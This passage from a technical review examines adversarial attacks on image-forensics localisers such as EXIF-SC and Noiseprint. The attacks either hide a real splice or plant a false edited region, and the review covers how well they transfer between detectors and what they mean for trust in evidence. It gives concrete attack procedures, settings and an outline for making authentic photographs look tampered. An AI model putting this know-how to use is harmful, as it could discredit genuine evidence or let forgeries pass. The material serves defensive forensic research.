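The attack lowered EXIF-SC's F1 from 0.91 to 0.70 on Columbia and from 0.57 to 0.35 on DSO-1, a set with more realistic splices. Noiseprint's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on Columbia and from 0.80 to 0.57 on DSO-1. These scores use a threshold chosen to suit the true mask, so even a worthless map scores well above zero. Rozsa and colleagues give reference scores of 0.57 on Columbia and 0.28 on DSO-1 for a map that marks every pixel as authentic.

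Noiseprint's clustering always makes two groups, so it can never produce such a map, and a perfect hiding attack is impossible. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that Noiseprint resisted better because its features are not compressed. EXIF-SC reduces the 49,152 values in a patch to 4,096, so many different patches must share the same features, and an attacker can exploit this.

The attack also relies on knowing where the splice is, which forgers usually do, and how the tool divides the picture. Fang and Stamm tested it without this knowledge on a version of EXIF-SC that places 30 patches along the longer side by default. With 30 patches, the attack lowered F1 on DSO-1 from 0.57 to 0.37. With 45, F1 fell to 0.42, or to 0.45 when the attacker also had to guess which part was unedited and used the top left corner. More than half of the original drop remained in both cases, so a wrong guess about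 the grid weakens the attack without defeating it.

### Planting a region with two feature targets

Boato and colleagues keep this procedure but give different patches different targets. The attacker first draws a target map that marks the false region and leaves the real splice blank. A patch should look edited if most of its pixels lie in the map's false region. Every other patch should look unedited, even if it belongs to the real splice.

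The attacker then chooses two feature vectors: tᵤ for patches that should look unedited and tₑ for patches that should look edited. If F is the feature extractor and tᵢ is whichever of the two applies to patch xᵢ, the loss for that patch is half the squared distance between its features and its target:

Lᵢ = ½‖tᵢ − F(xᵢ)‖²

Backpropagation through F gives the gradient of Lᵢ with respect to the patch's pixels. The attacker puts each patch's gradient back at the patch's position in the picture. Together they form an array G of the same size as the picture, and one update changes the whole picture:

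x ← x − α · G / max|G|

Dividing by the largest entry in G means that one pixel value moves by exactly α and the others move in proportion to their gradients, whereas PGD moves every value by the same amount. Patches far from their target tend to have large gradients, so they change the most. The attacker does not compute a heatmap at any step. Boato and colleagues set α to 5 brightness levels and run 50 iterations, the same settings as Rozsa and colleagues.

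### What counts as "edited" for each detector

For EXIF-SC, Boato and colleagues average the features of the unedited patches and multiply the result by ten to get tᵤ, the target for "unedited". The target for "edited" is tₑ = −tᵤ.

Suppose there were only two features instead of 4,096, and the unedited patches averaged (1, 0). Then tᵤ would be (10, 0) and tₑ would be (−10, 0). Consider three patches from the picture:

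| Patch | Features before | Target | Loss before | Features after moving 40% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | (1.2, 0.3) | (10, 0) | 38.8 | (4.7, 0.2) |
| Real splice | (0.4, 1.5) | (10, 0) | 47.2 | (4.2, 0.9) |
| False region | (0.9, −0.2) | (−10, 0) | 59.4 | (−3.5, −0.1) |

Before the attack, the splice is 1.4 from the background patch, farther than the patch in the chosen region, which is 0.6 away. After the attack, the splice is 0.9 from the background and the false region is 8.2 away. No patch has reached its target, but a clustering algorithm would now separate the false region from everything else.

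The example suggests why the factor of ten helps. With targets at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), even a perfect attack would leave the two groups only 2 apart. The example also simplifies EXIF-SC, which feeds pairs of feature vectors to a trained network instead of measuring the distance between them. This network is not guaranteed to treat opposite vectors as inconsistent, but it generally did in the experiments.

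Noiseprint needs different targets because its features are the noise residual. Here tᵤ is a vector of zeros, which is meant to erase the camera's fingerprint from both the background and the real splice. For tₑ, Boato and colleagues average the residuals of the patches in the real splice and multiply by five, so the false region receives an exaggerated copy of that splice's fingerprint. For example, with two features and a splice average of (0.6, −0.4), tᵤ would be (0, 0) and tₑ would be (3, −2).

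The rounding that blocks the gradient may help the attacker at this stage. Small residuals probably round to the same level. If so, the residuals of the background and the splice only have to be close to zero to produce similar counts. The averaging should also preserve some of the fingerprint if the patches line up with its repeating parts. Cozzolino and Verdoliva note that the residual depends on position, partly because of JPEG's 8 × 8 grid. When Rozsa and colleagues attacked Noiseprint, they divided pictures into 8 × 8 patches, which keeps each patch at the same position relative to that grid.

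### How closely the maps matched their targets

Boato and colleagues tested the attack on spliced pictures from Columbia and DSO-1. For each picture, they placed one of three object shapes where it did not overlap the real splice. The shape was a fifth as tall as the picture and covered about 2% of its pixels. They computed one AUC against the target map and another against the true mask. They also scaled each heatmap from 0 to 1 before taking the median score in each area.

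| Detector | Pictures | AUC for false region, before → after | AUC for real splice, before → after | Median in false region, after | Median in real splice, after | Median in background, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC | Columbia | 0.34 → 0.98 | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| EXIF-SC | DSO-1 | 0.48 → 0.93 | 0.82 → 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Noiseprint | Columbia | 0.40 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
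| Noiseprint | DSO-1 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Before the attack, the AUC for the false region is below 0.5 because the target map counts the real splice as untouched, yet the splice scores higher than the false region. The effect is stronger on Columbia because its splices are large. After the attack, the AUC for the real splice stays above 0.5, so its pixels still tend to score slightly higher than the rest, but the difference is too small to notice on a heatmap.

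These results are strong evidence that an attacker can move the highest scores to a chosen place, but weaker evidence that the flagged area will match the intended outline. An AUC of 0.98 means that, on average, 2% of the pixels outside the false region score higher than a pixel inside it. Since the region covers only 2% of the picture, these pixels take up about as much space as the region does. For EXIF-SC on DSO-1, the same calculation gives an area more than three times as large as the region. The flagged area could therefore extend well beyond the intended border.

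EXIF-SC's map is coarse. In the largest Columbia pictures, 1152 × 768 pixels, 2% of the area is about 17,700 pixels, barely more than a single 128 × 128 patch. In the smallest, it is about half a patch. Boato and colleagues describe their patches as non-overlapping, but the false region would often not cover most of any single 128 × 128 patch, and then no patch would receive the "edited" target. They probably used smaller or overlapping patches for EXIF-SC, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which.

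A ragged border around the false region might not make an analyst suspicious. Cozzolino and Verdoliva leave out pixels near the edge of an edit when they score localisers, because all the methods are unreliable there.

Planting a false region also seems to make the real splice harder to find. Boato and colleagues ran their own implementation of the earlier hiding attack and compared the AUC for the real splice, where a lower value means better hiding:

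| Detector | Pictures | Hiding attack by Rozsa and colleagues | Attack by Boato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC | Columbia | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| EXIF-SC | DSO-1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Noiseprint | Columbia | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Noiseprint | DSO-1 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

A weak reimplementation is unlikely to explain the gap, because Rozsa and colleagues themselves reported similar values in three of the four cases and a worse one, 0.86, for Noiseprint on Columbia. The false region may explain it, because clustering has to separate something and the false region is easier to find than the splice. The new feature targets may also hide splices better on their own. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include a run that uses the new "unedited" target on every patch.

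All these figures come from the detector under attack, and the false region mostly fails to appear when the analyst uses the other one.

### What an analyst would see

An AUC can be high even when the heatmap shows little contrast, so Boato and colleagues also measure visibility, the median score in an area minus the median score in the background. On Columbia, the attack lowered the real splice's visibility with EXIF-SC from 0.66 to 0.03 and raised the false region's from 0.02 to 0.80. With Noiseprint, the splice's visibility fell from 0.27 to 0.01 and the false region's rose from 0.02 to 0.66. Some of the figures for unattacked DSO-1 pictures are inconsistent, so the Columbia results are a more reliable measure of the change in visibility.

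An analyst who looks at the heatmap would therefore see one bright patch in the attacker's chosen place and almost nothing at the splice. If the analyst turns the heatmap into a mask, the result depends on the threshold:

- **The threshold with the highest F1 against the true mask.** The mask covers at least 85% of the real splice, but also more than half of the background. Only someone who already knows the true mask could choose this threshold, and the result would still be close to useless.
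- **Otsu's method, or the midpoint of the scores.** The mask misses nearly all of the splice and covers much of the false region. EXIF-SC's median score in the false region on DSO-1 is 0.46, just below the midpoint of 0.5, so a typical mask there may cover only about half of the region.
- **The highest-scoring 2% of pixels.** This is the size of the false region, so the rule suits the attacker well. The splice is again almost absent.
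- **The highest-scoring 20% of pixels.** Part of the splice appears, along with a lot of background. The false region is too small to account for more than a tenth of the marks.

The last rule is the most likely to make an analyst doubt the map, but the analyst still can't tell from it which marks are real. The other practical rules produce a small, compact mask that looks like a successful detection.

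Boato and colleagues also show a few pictures in which the false region partly or completely overlaps the real splice, but they give no success rate for these cases. In the pictures shown, both detectors highlighted the target accurately. An attacker might use this to make an edit look smaller than it is, for instance by getting the detector to mark only part of a pasted object.

### How much the attack changes the picture

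The step size limits how much a pixel value can change in each iteration, but not in total. A value that moved five levels in the same direction every time would change by 250 levels after 50 iterations, almost the full range from black to white. Boato and colleagues write that the attack preserves the picture's quality, but they report no PSNR or other image-quality score, and no measure of the perturbation's size.

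The hiding attack by Rozsa and colleagues, with the same step size and number of iterations, gives a rough idea of how much the pixels change. On Columbia and DSO-1, the largest change to any pixel value averaged between 18 and 25 levels, depending on the detector and the set, far above the cap of 3 that Fang and Stamm set for PGD. But most values changed much less. The total size of the perturbations on DSO-1 implies a typical change of about one level for EXIF-SC (a PSNR of about 47 decibels) and half a level for Noiseprint (about 54 decibels). Both PSNRs are well above Fang and Stamm's 40-decibel mark.

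Planting a false region probably takes a larger perturbation than hiding a real one. In the hiding attack, most patches are unedited and start near the target, so they need little change. The attack on EXIF-SC multiplies that target by ten, so every patch starts far from it, and successive steps are more likely to push in the same direction and add up. Rozsa and colleagues also keep the iteration that brought the patches closest to the target, while Boato and colleagues stop after the fiftieth.

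Boato and colleagues did not test any defences. They did not check whether the false region survives recompression or resizing, and they did not attack a detector trained to resist perturbations. Nearly two years later, *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) reviewed the field and still listed attacks on intermediate features as a weakness of localisers without an end-to-end gradient.

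### Starting from an unedited photograph

Boato and colleagues attacked only pictures that already contained a splice. Whether the attack would work on an authentic photograph depends on where its "edited" target comes from.

For EXIF-SC, both targets come from unedited patches, and all patches in an authentic photograph are unedited. An attacker could average the features of all its patches, multiply by ten, reverse the sign for the false region and run the same 50 iterations. The task might even be easier without a real splice to hide. This is an inference, but the method does not have to change.

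The Noiseprint method fails at the first step on an authentic photograph, because it averages the residuals of spliced patches and the photograph has no such patches. An attacker could instead paste part of another camera's picture into a copy of the photograph, average the residuals there, and use the result as the target for the original. The optimisation would work in the same way, since LOTS can use any feature vector as a target. This target might be harder to reach in the original photograph, and only an experiment could show how much harder.

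Research on camera identification makes this repair more plausible. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) describes an attack that estimates one camera's sensor pattern, scales it to suit the content of another picture and adds it to that picture. It also describes SpoC, a method that uses a neural network to add a camera model's traces to a picture and fools networks that identify camera models. Both methods aim to mislead an analyst about which camera took the picture, and neither result shows that adding a pattern or traces to only one area would produce a convincing false region.

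Fang and Stamm provide more direct evidence. They altered an authentic photograph so that localisers, including Noiseprint, marked a woman in it as spliced. However, this is a single example, and their method is different because a trained generator supplies the false traces, so it needs no features from a real splice.

An attacker could also make an area stand out with much cruder edits. Huh and colleagues trained EXIF-SC to detect when two patches have undergone different blurring, resizing or recompression, so lightly blurring one person might be enough to get that person flagged. Fang and Stamm consider similar edits, such as adding noise to one area, and argue that further analysis would probably identify the processing and show that the content was real. Boato and colleagues don't compare their attack with such edits, so it isn't clear how much using the gradient helps when the only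 goal is to get an area marked.

Whichever method the attacker uses, the false region probably has to cover less than half of the picture. Noiseprint treats the dominant group of patches as genuine and looks for departures from it, so if an attacker gave most of the picture the "edited" features, the tool might well flag the remainder. Cozzolino and Verdoliva point out that localisers of this kind sometimes produce inverted heatmaps, with the edited part dark and the rest bright, so they score each heatmap both ways and keep the better result.

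A direct test could use the 183 authentic photographs in Columbia and the 100 in DSO-1, with the same shapes, targets and measures.

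## What carries over to detectors the attacker does not know

The attacks described so far require access to at least the network at the core of the detector. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the analyst will use has to build the attack on a known detector and rely on it transferring to the analyst's. In the few published tests, attacks that hide an edit often transfer to a different detector, but attacks that create a false region mostly don't.

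### Erasing a mark and drawing one

Transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task on similar pictures respond to some of the same traces. In the earlier example, changing 30,000 pixel values by two brightness levels each moved a logit from −4 to +7.8. Suppose a second detector's derivatives are the same size but match the first detector's in sign for only 60% of the values. The changes to the other 40% lower the logit, so the net shift is only a fifth as large, about 2.4. The logit rises from −4 to −1.6 and the probability to 0.16, well below a threshold of 0.5. For the probability to reach the threshold, the signs would have to match for 67% of the values.

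The same small shift could be enough to hide an edit. If the second detector gives an edited pixel a score of 0.7, lowering its logit by 2.4 reduces the score to about 0.18. Edited pixels tend to start closer to the threshold than untouched ones, because many real edits score only moderately high while untouched pixels often score close to zero.

Success is also easier to achieve when hiding, because many different wrong maps lower F1 against the true mask, while only one kind of map shows the chosen region. Suppose a map has 1,000 patches, and a transferred perturbation gives each patch the label the attacker wants 90% of the time:

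- **Hiding an edit of 20 patches.** The map marks about 2 of the edited patches and 98 untouched ones. F1 against the true mask is 0.03, which looks like a nearly perfect attack.
- **Planting a false region of 20 patches.** The map marks about 18 patches in the region and 98 elsewhere. F1 against the target map is only 0.26.

The example exaggerates the difference in some ways. The 98 stray marks would stop the first picture from passing as authentic, and an analyst might still notice the dense cluster in the second. But errors in real maps tend to form clumps, which could look as much like edits as the false region does.

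An attacker can also hide a manipulation by damaging the faint traces that many detectors rely on. But to make the analyst's detector flag a chosen region, the attacker has to add a trace that it treats as foreign, and detectors differ in what they treat as foreign.

### A false region on the wrong detector

Boato and colleagues provide the only systematic test of whether a planted region transfers to another detector. They attacked EXIF-SC and examined the resulting pictures with Noiseprint, then attacked Noiseprint and examined the results with EXIF-SC. They also stacked the attacks, running the attack on the second detector on pictures already altered to fool the first. Each cell below gives the AUC for the false region, then the AUC for the real splice.

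| Analyst's detector | Pictures | No attack | Only the other detector attacked | Both attacked, analyst's last | Both attacked, analyst's first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC | Columbia | 0.34 / 0.94 | 0.44 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.63 |
| EXIF-SC | DSO-1 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.67 | 0.93 / 0.69 |
| Noiseprint | Columbia | 0.40 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.63 |
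| Noiseprint | DSO-1 | 0.46 / 0.91 | 0.47 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

When the attack targeted a different detector from the one run on the image, the AUC for the false region stayed between 0.44 and 0.52, close to chance. The region's median score was at most 0.07 above the background, so an analyst would see no mark in the chosen place. When the attack targeted the same detector, the median score was 0.39 to 0.80 above the background.

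The attack on EXIF-SC partly hid the real splice from Noiseprint, lowering Noiseprint's AUC from 0.85 to 0.70 on Columbia and from 0.91 to 0.82 on DSO-1, but the false region did not transfer. This is the most direct evidence that hiding a splice transfers more easily than creating a false region. However, it covers only two detectors and one direction, since the attack on Noiseprint barely affected EXIF-SC's detection of the splice.

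Stacking the attacks made the false region visible on both detectors, with AUCs from 0.92 to 1.00. Boato and colleagues conclude from the failed transfer that the two tools measure quite different statistical properties. That difference may also explain why stacking works, because the second perturbation can leave most of the first one's effect intact.

The order of the attacks made little difference to EXIF-SC but affected Noiseprint. Noiseprint's AUC for the real splice on DSO-1 was 0.77 when the attack on EXIF-SC came last and 0.52 when it came first. The splice's median score was only 0.06 above the background, compared with 0.37 for the false region, so Boato and colleagues' description of this as restoring Noiseprint's performance seems too strong. They also report that a stronger "edited" target for Noiseprint reduces the problem.

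An attacker can make two detectors flag the same region, but only by attacking each of them. Boato and colleagues did not apply more than two attacks to the same image, or combine an attack on a consistency-based tool with one on a segmentation-based localiser. They also did not report how much the second attack degrades the image.

### Hiding edits from unseen localisers

Wang and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of detectors, but only for attacks that hide a forgery. They computed perturbations on OSN with a blank target map and ran the attacked pictures through five other localisers. The table gives F1 against the true mask before and after the attack. Coverage contains 100 forgeries and IMD contains 2,010.

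| Localiser | Columbia | Coverage | DSO-1 | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSN (attacked directly) | 0.71 → 0.12 | 0.26 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.04 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.53 → 0.00 | 0.16 → 0.01 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.64 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.11 |
| TruFor | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.53 → 0.34 | 0.90 → 0.35 | 0.72 → 0.43 |
| CAT-Net | 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.33 → 0.04 | 0.67 → 0.20 |
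| Noiseprint | 0.36 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.29 → 0.04 | – |

TruFor was the most accurate localiser on DSO-1 before the attack, and its F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.35 even though the attack never used it. On Columbia, its F1 fell by only 0.08. The effect of a transferred perturbation therefore depends heavily on the pictures as well as the detector, and an attacker who can't run the analyst's tool can't reliably predict that effect.

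CAT-Net's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.91 on Columbia and rose slightly on Coverage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between CAT-Net and OSN and to CAT-Net's insensitivity to small perturbations. Insensitivity could explain an unchanged score, but not a rise. It also doesn't fit the results on the other two datasets, where the same attack removed most of CAT-Net's accuracy.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the model used to compute it. On CASIAv1, a perturbation computed on MVSS-Net lowered OSN's F1 from 0.51 to 0.23, but one computed on PSCC-Net lowered it only to 0.33.

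Some of this transfer may be ordinary damage to forensic traces. On CASIAv1, JPEG compression, which doesn't use any detector, lowered CAT-Net's F1 to 0.29, further than the transferred perturbation did (0.41). TruFor's F1 was lower after the attack (0.44) than after compression (0.57), so at least for TruFor the perturbation seems to do something more specific. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would help separate the two effects, but the experiments don't include one.

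General damage to an image can hide an edit from many detectors, but it can't make them flag a region the attacker chose. Even TruFor's large drop in performance on DSO-1 is therefore weak evidence that a false region would transfer to it.

### Trained generators and limited queries

Fang and Stamm mainly use their generator to hide splices. They trained it against the networks inside Forensic Similarity Graph and EXIF-SC, then tested it on Noiseprint, which they had not used in training. Noiseprint's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.47 on DSO-1 and from 0.81 to 0.69 on Columbia.

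Training against both networks was important. Generators trained against only one of them lowered Noiseprint's F1 on DSO-1 to 0.59 or 0.64, and they transferred poorly between the two networks. EXIF-SC's network wrongly matches 13.6% of unaltered patch pairs from different cameras. A generator trained only against the other network raised this to just 15.6%, while one trained against both raised it to 97.4%. Training against several different networks probably makes the generator change traces that detectors have in common.

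The same paper contains the only published hint that a false region can transfer. Noiseprint was one of the localisers that marked the unaltered woman as spliced. If Fang and Stamm used a generator trained like the others, the attack had never used Noiseprint. This differs from the result of Boato and colleagues, perhaps because the generator creates false camera traces that several tools can detect, rather than exploiting one tool's features. The evidence is only one picture, but it suggests that the failure to transfer may be specific to the attack method.

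Zhuo and colleagues tested SEAR, their hiding attack, against ManTra-Net and SPAN, using small stand-in models during the attack. SEAR cut ManTra-Net's F1 by 87% to 96% and SPAN's by 58% to 97%, depending on the dataset. In a further test without a stand-in, it cut the F1 of a localiser called SATFL by 80% on a new collection of pictures. SEAR's training used a localiser with SATFL's design, so although Zhuo and colleagues call this test purely black-box, it is better evidence about new pictures than about unknown detectors.

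Experiments by Zhuo and colleagues also suggest that the pattern of errors changes when an attack transfers. They report that conventional gradient attacks reversed the mask less when computed on stand-in detectors, although F1 still fell. An attacker who needs a particular map would lose some of the reversal, which is the part of the effect that matters for that goal. However, the paper gives no figures for the reversal in this setting, and the attacks may have been weaker overall.

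An attacker may instead be able to submit pictures to the analyst's detector and see the resulting maps. *Query-efficient Attack for Black-box Image Inpainting Forensics via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used such queries to hide inpainting, which fills part of a picture with generated content. The attack needed an average of 2.44 queries per picture and lowered F1 on three localisers from 0.72–0.85 to 0.21–0.24. The average PSNR was above 42 decibels. The query count excludes training, during which the attack repeatedly queried one of the localisers, IID-Net.

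Mo and colleagues compared their query attack with FGSM, which had full access to the localisers. On IID-Net, the two attacks produced almost the same F1, 0.21 and 0.22, but FGSM made the localiser mark most of the picture, while the query attack made most of it look untouched.

Queries might also help an attacker plant a region, because each returned map shows where the marks are relative to the target. Planting a region would probably take more queries than hiding one, since the attacker has to control the outline as well as the overall level of the scores. Mo and colleagues did not test planting.

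### Knowing only the public backbone

Many recent detectors extract features with a large vision model that anyone can download, called the backbone. One example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. Developers often freeze the backbone's weights and train only a small network on top. An attacker who has the backbone can compute how each pixel affects the features without knowing the rest of the detector.

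Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, used only CLIP to attack six detectors that classify whole pictures. The attack hides forgeries by moving their features towards those of authentic pictures. With ε at 8/255, SIDA's accuracy on locally edited pictures fell from 93.7% to 10.0%, and LEGION's accuracy on generated pictures fell from 74.7% to 0.5%. FakeVLM was the most resistant, with accuracy falling from 99.3% to 37.6%. Five of the six detectors use variants of the same CLIP architecture, which makes this a favourable case for transfer.

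SIDA can also localise edits and explain its verdict in text. After the attack on one generated picture, SIDA's explanation changed from describing incorrect reflections to praising the accurate light. Li and colleagues do not measure how the attack affected SIDA's maps.

Their attack also makes authentic photographs look more authentic, so it can't be used to discredit them. A cruder attack they used for comparison, which only pushes the features away from their original values, lowered accuracy on authentic photographs from 95.3% to 78.4% for SIDA and from 67.2% to 41.1% for a detector called Effort. Disturbing a public backbone can therefore make a detector call some real photographs fake, but it doesn't control where any marks would appear.

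Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, designed an attack that can push a detector towards either verdict, real or generated. They again tested whole-image detectors, each with a frozen backbone. The attack reversed 100% of correct verdicts with CLIP, 99% with Swin and 56% with DINOv2. An attack with full access to the detector reversed 100%, 100% and 62%, so knowing more than the backbone added little. Generated pictures outnumbered photographs by nine to one, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for each direction. With DINOv2, the success rate for hiding generated pictures could therefore be very different from the rate for discrediting real ones.

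These results are for an attacker who trains a substitute for the missing part on the same data the detector's developers used. The success rate on CLIP fell to 85% with different training data, and to 70% when the data augmentation was also unknown. A wrong guess about the backbone reduced the success rate much more. Perturbations computed on CLIP succeeded about 56% of the time on Swin, and vice versa, but perturbations from either succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time on DINOv2. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training makes its outputs change more smoothly. Their attack ran for only 14 iterations, so a longer one might do better.

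Localisers are also starting to be built on frozen general-purpose models. In *Off-the-shelf Vision Models Benefit Image Manipulation Localization*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) train only a small adapter on top of such models. *ForensicsSAM* (2025) reports that attacks on the general-purpose model alone can mislead localisers of this kind. TRAIL, the localiser that Kumar and colleagues built on DINO, has no trained part beyond the public encoder, so an attacker who has the encoder and the settings can reproduce the whole detector.

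None of these backbone attacks makes a detector flag a region the attacker chose. The closest result is still the one by Boato and colleagues, whose attacker knows the feature extractor of a consistency-based tool but not its later steps. Doing the same to a localiser with a private adapter would be harder, because the attacker would also need to know which features the adapter uses as signs of editing. Training a substitute adapter might provide this information, as it did for whole-picture verdicts, but this is an inference.

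### How realistic full knowledge is

Many of the strongest published localisers are public. Wang and colleagues attacked the officially released models of OSN, MVSS-Net and PSCC-Net, and *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* tests four localisers that it describes as open-source and state of the art. Li and colleagues call white-box access to detectors unrealistic, and Mo and colleagues argue that most forensic systems are closed to attackers. This may be true of commercial and police tools, but Li and colleagues themselves used official weights for their six detectors, even though their attack didn't need them.

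An attacker can realistically have full knowledge of a published localiser, so it is sensible for security tests to assume this. The attacker often does not know which localiser the analyst will choose, how the analyst will resize the picture, or whether anyone has retrained the model privately. This uncertainty matters more when the attacker wants a region flagged than when they want an edit hidden, because a wrong guess can leave the chosen region unmarked. The attacker can reduce the uncertainty by attacking several likely tools in turn, or avoid it entirely by choosing the detector and publishing the heatmap themselves.

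A private detector built on a public backbone is less secure than it may seem. The attacks on CLIP-based detectors show that an attacker could realistically hide forgeries and change whole-picture verdicts even when the rest of the detector is secret. If the whole detector is private and the attacker can't query it, they might still hide an edit from it, but probably couldn't count on making it flag one particular person.

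## What a false region does to trust in forensic evidence

An attacker can use a false region to make an authentic picture look edited, to draw an analyst away from a real edit, or to overwhelm a service with false alarms. In every case the attacker has to alter the file before anyone examines it. The perturbation is part of the pixels, so it doesn't affect unaltered copies.

### Who gains and what they have to control

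Discrediting an authentic picture helps the people it embarrasses or incriminates. They usually didn't take the picture, so someone else has a clean copy, and they need analysts to examine the altered one instead. They could repost the altered copy until it is easier to find than the original, hand it over in a lawsuit, or run a localiser on it themselves and publish the heatmap. Anyone who has the original can run the same localiser on it and see that the false region isn't flagged. The attack therefore works best when the original is lost or nobody can tell which copy came first. A provenance record could settle which did.

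A forger has an easier task, because the forged file may be the only version anyone sees. The forger makes the detector flag something harmless, such as a parked car. The analyst compares the car with other photographs of the scene, finds nothing wrong, and may dismiss the whole result as a false alarm. Boato and colleagues showed that the real splice can almost vanish from the heatmap at the same time. An analyst might try another tool if the heatmap of a suspicious picture were blank, but may not if it shows one clear mark, because that looks like an answer.

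Flooding a platform or fact-checking service with false alarms helps anyone whose forgeries it would otherwise catch. The attacker has to submit many files and know enough about the service's detector to trigger it. The location of the flagged regions hardly matters, so a cruder attack is enough. The attack can also be fast. The generator that Zhu and colleagues trained could process 2,000 pictures in 20 seconds.

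### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Suppose a service checks 10,000 pictures, of which 2% are edited. Its detector flags 90% of the edited pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones. An attacker then perturbs 100 of the authentic pictures and makes the detector flag a chosen region in 98% of them. The 98% is assumed because no published test gives a success rate for this attack on authentic pictures.

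| | No attack | 100 authentic pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures flagged (of 200) | 180 | 180 |
| Attacker's chosen pictures flagged (of 100) | 5 | 98 |
| Other authentic pictures flagged (of 9,700) | 485 | 485 |
| Share of flagged pictures that are edited | 27% | 24% |
| Share of all pictures judged correctly | 94.9% | 94.0% |

Even without an attack, almost three quarters of the flagged pictures are authentic, because authentic pictures are much more common than manipulated ones. The attack lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but for people who rely on the 100 chosen pictures, it raises the chance of a false accusation from 5% to 98%.

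The service might not notice the attack. It doesn't know which pictures are edited, so it can only watch the number of flags, which rises from 670 to 763. If the attacker chose ten pictures instead of 100, the number would rise by about nine, which is less than the chance variation of about 22 between batches of 10,000.

Flooding affects the average much more. If the attacker adds 2,000 perturbed pictures to the original 10,000 and again succeeds with 98% of them, the service flags 2,630 pictures, of which only 7% are edited. Reviewers would have to check about 15 flagged pictures to find one real edit, compared with about four before. They might ignore the flags or raise the threshold, and either response would let more forgeries through.

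### Why a compact mark persuades

Real edits often cover one object, while natural false alarms tend to be scattered, so reviewers have reason to take a compact mark more seriously. Suppose half of the correctly flagged pictures in the example have a compact mark on a plausible object, but only a tenth of the false alarms do. Without an attack, about 65% of the pictures with such a mark would be edited, compared with 27% of flagged pictures in general. If all 98 successful attacks also produce compact marks, the share drops to 38%. The attack most weakens the feature that careful reviewers would use to tell real edits from false alarms.

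How much a compact mark deserves this trust depends on how detectors behave when nobody attacks them. Localisers often draw poor masks on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. *SARIF* took models trained on one collection of forgeries and tested them on seven others. Its own localiser's average F1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and MVSS-Net's ranged from 0.17 to 0.54.

Localisers sometimes mark the wrong part of a picture. For *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) built 25,624 test images from 2,485 photographs, many by keeping the main subject and replacing the background. They tested six localisers, including TruFor and MVSS-Net, and B-Free, a detector of AI-generated images. The localisers marked the genuine subject instead of the false background. An analyst could conclude that someone had pasted a person into the scene when the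 person was the only authentic part.

A more basic problem with heatmaps from whole-image classifiers is that the highlighted area may have little to do with the verdict. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested this on a detector of fake product-review photographs. They deleted the area a heatmap highlighted and checked whether the detector's score fell more than when they used a random map. An early version of their detector labelled 96 of 100 edited pictures real, and no heatmap they tried on it beat a random map. With a better version, 12 of 17 kinds of heatmap beat a random map on edited pictures, and 8 did on fully generated ones. No variant of Grad-CAM beat a random map on either kind of picture.

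Kuturin and colleagues also found that a map that always highlights the centre of the picture can score well on pooled localisation measures, because the edited object is often in the centre. Such a map looks sensible but doesn't use the detector. They caution that even heatmaps that passed the deletion test may not be faithful explanations.

### What detectors react to, and how often they are wrong

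*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) explains why many whole-image detectors can't show where an image was edited. Many AI editors pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, even when they repaint only a small area. This removes some fine detail everywhere, and detectors learn to recognise that loss.

To test this, Nebioglu and colleagues edited 30,000 photographs with AI, then restored the original pixels outside the edited area. The generated content stayed the same, but most of the detectors that had caught the edits now missed them. The table shows seven detectors, including the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine. The false-alarm rates are calculated from Nebioglu and colleagues' precision and recall figures for equal numbers of real and edited pictures.

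| Detector | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Edited pictures flagged | Flagged after the original background was put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 0.5% | 89% | 11% |
| Hive Moderation | 0.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Sightengine | 1% | 86% | 12% |
| DDA | 3% | 98% | 20% |
| B-Free | 3% | 98% | 65% |
| C2P-CLIP | 26% | 66% | 38% |
| SPAI | 42% | 74% | 51% |

The low false-alarm rates apply only to photographs that have not been through an autoencoder. When Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through one without editing them, Corvi2023 labelled 91% of them fake. Uluirmak and Kurban found that B-Free also flagged most of their authentic pictures after a similar step. They point out that flagging harmlessly processed pictures can discredit genuine evidence.

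Ordinary compression can also change a detector's verdict. Kuturin and colleagues saved 1,500 real and 1,500 generated pictures in eight different ways. For 33% of the pictures, their better detector's score crossed the threshold in at least one of the eight versions. The rate was 59% for generated pictures, which implies about 7% for real photographs.

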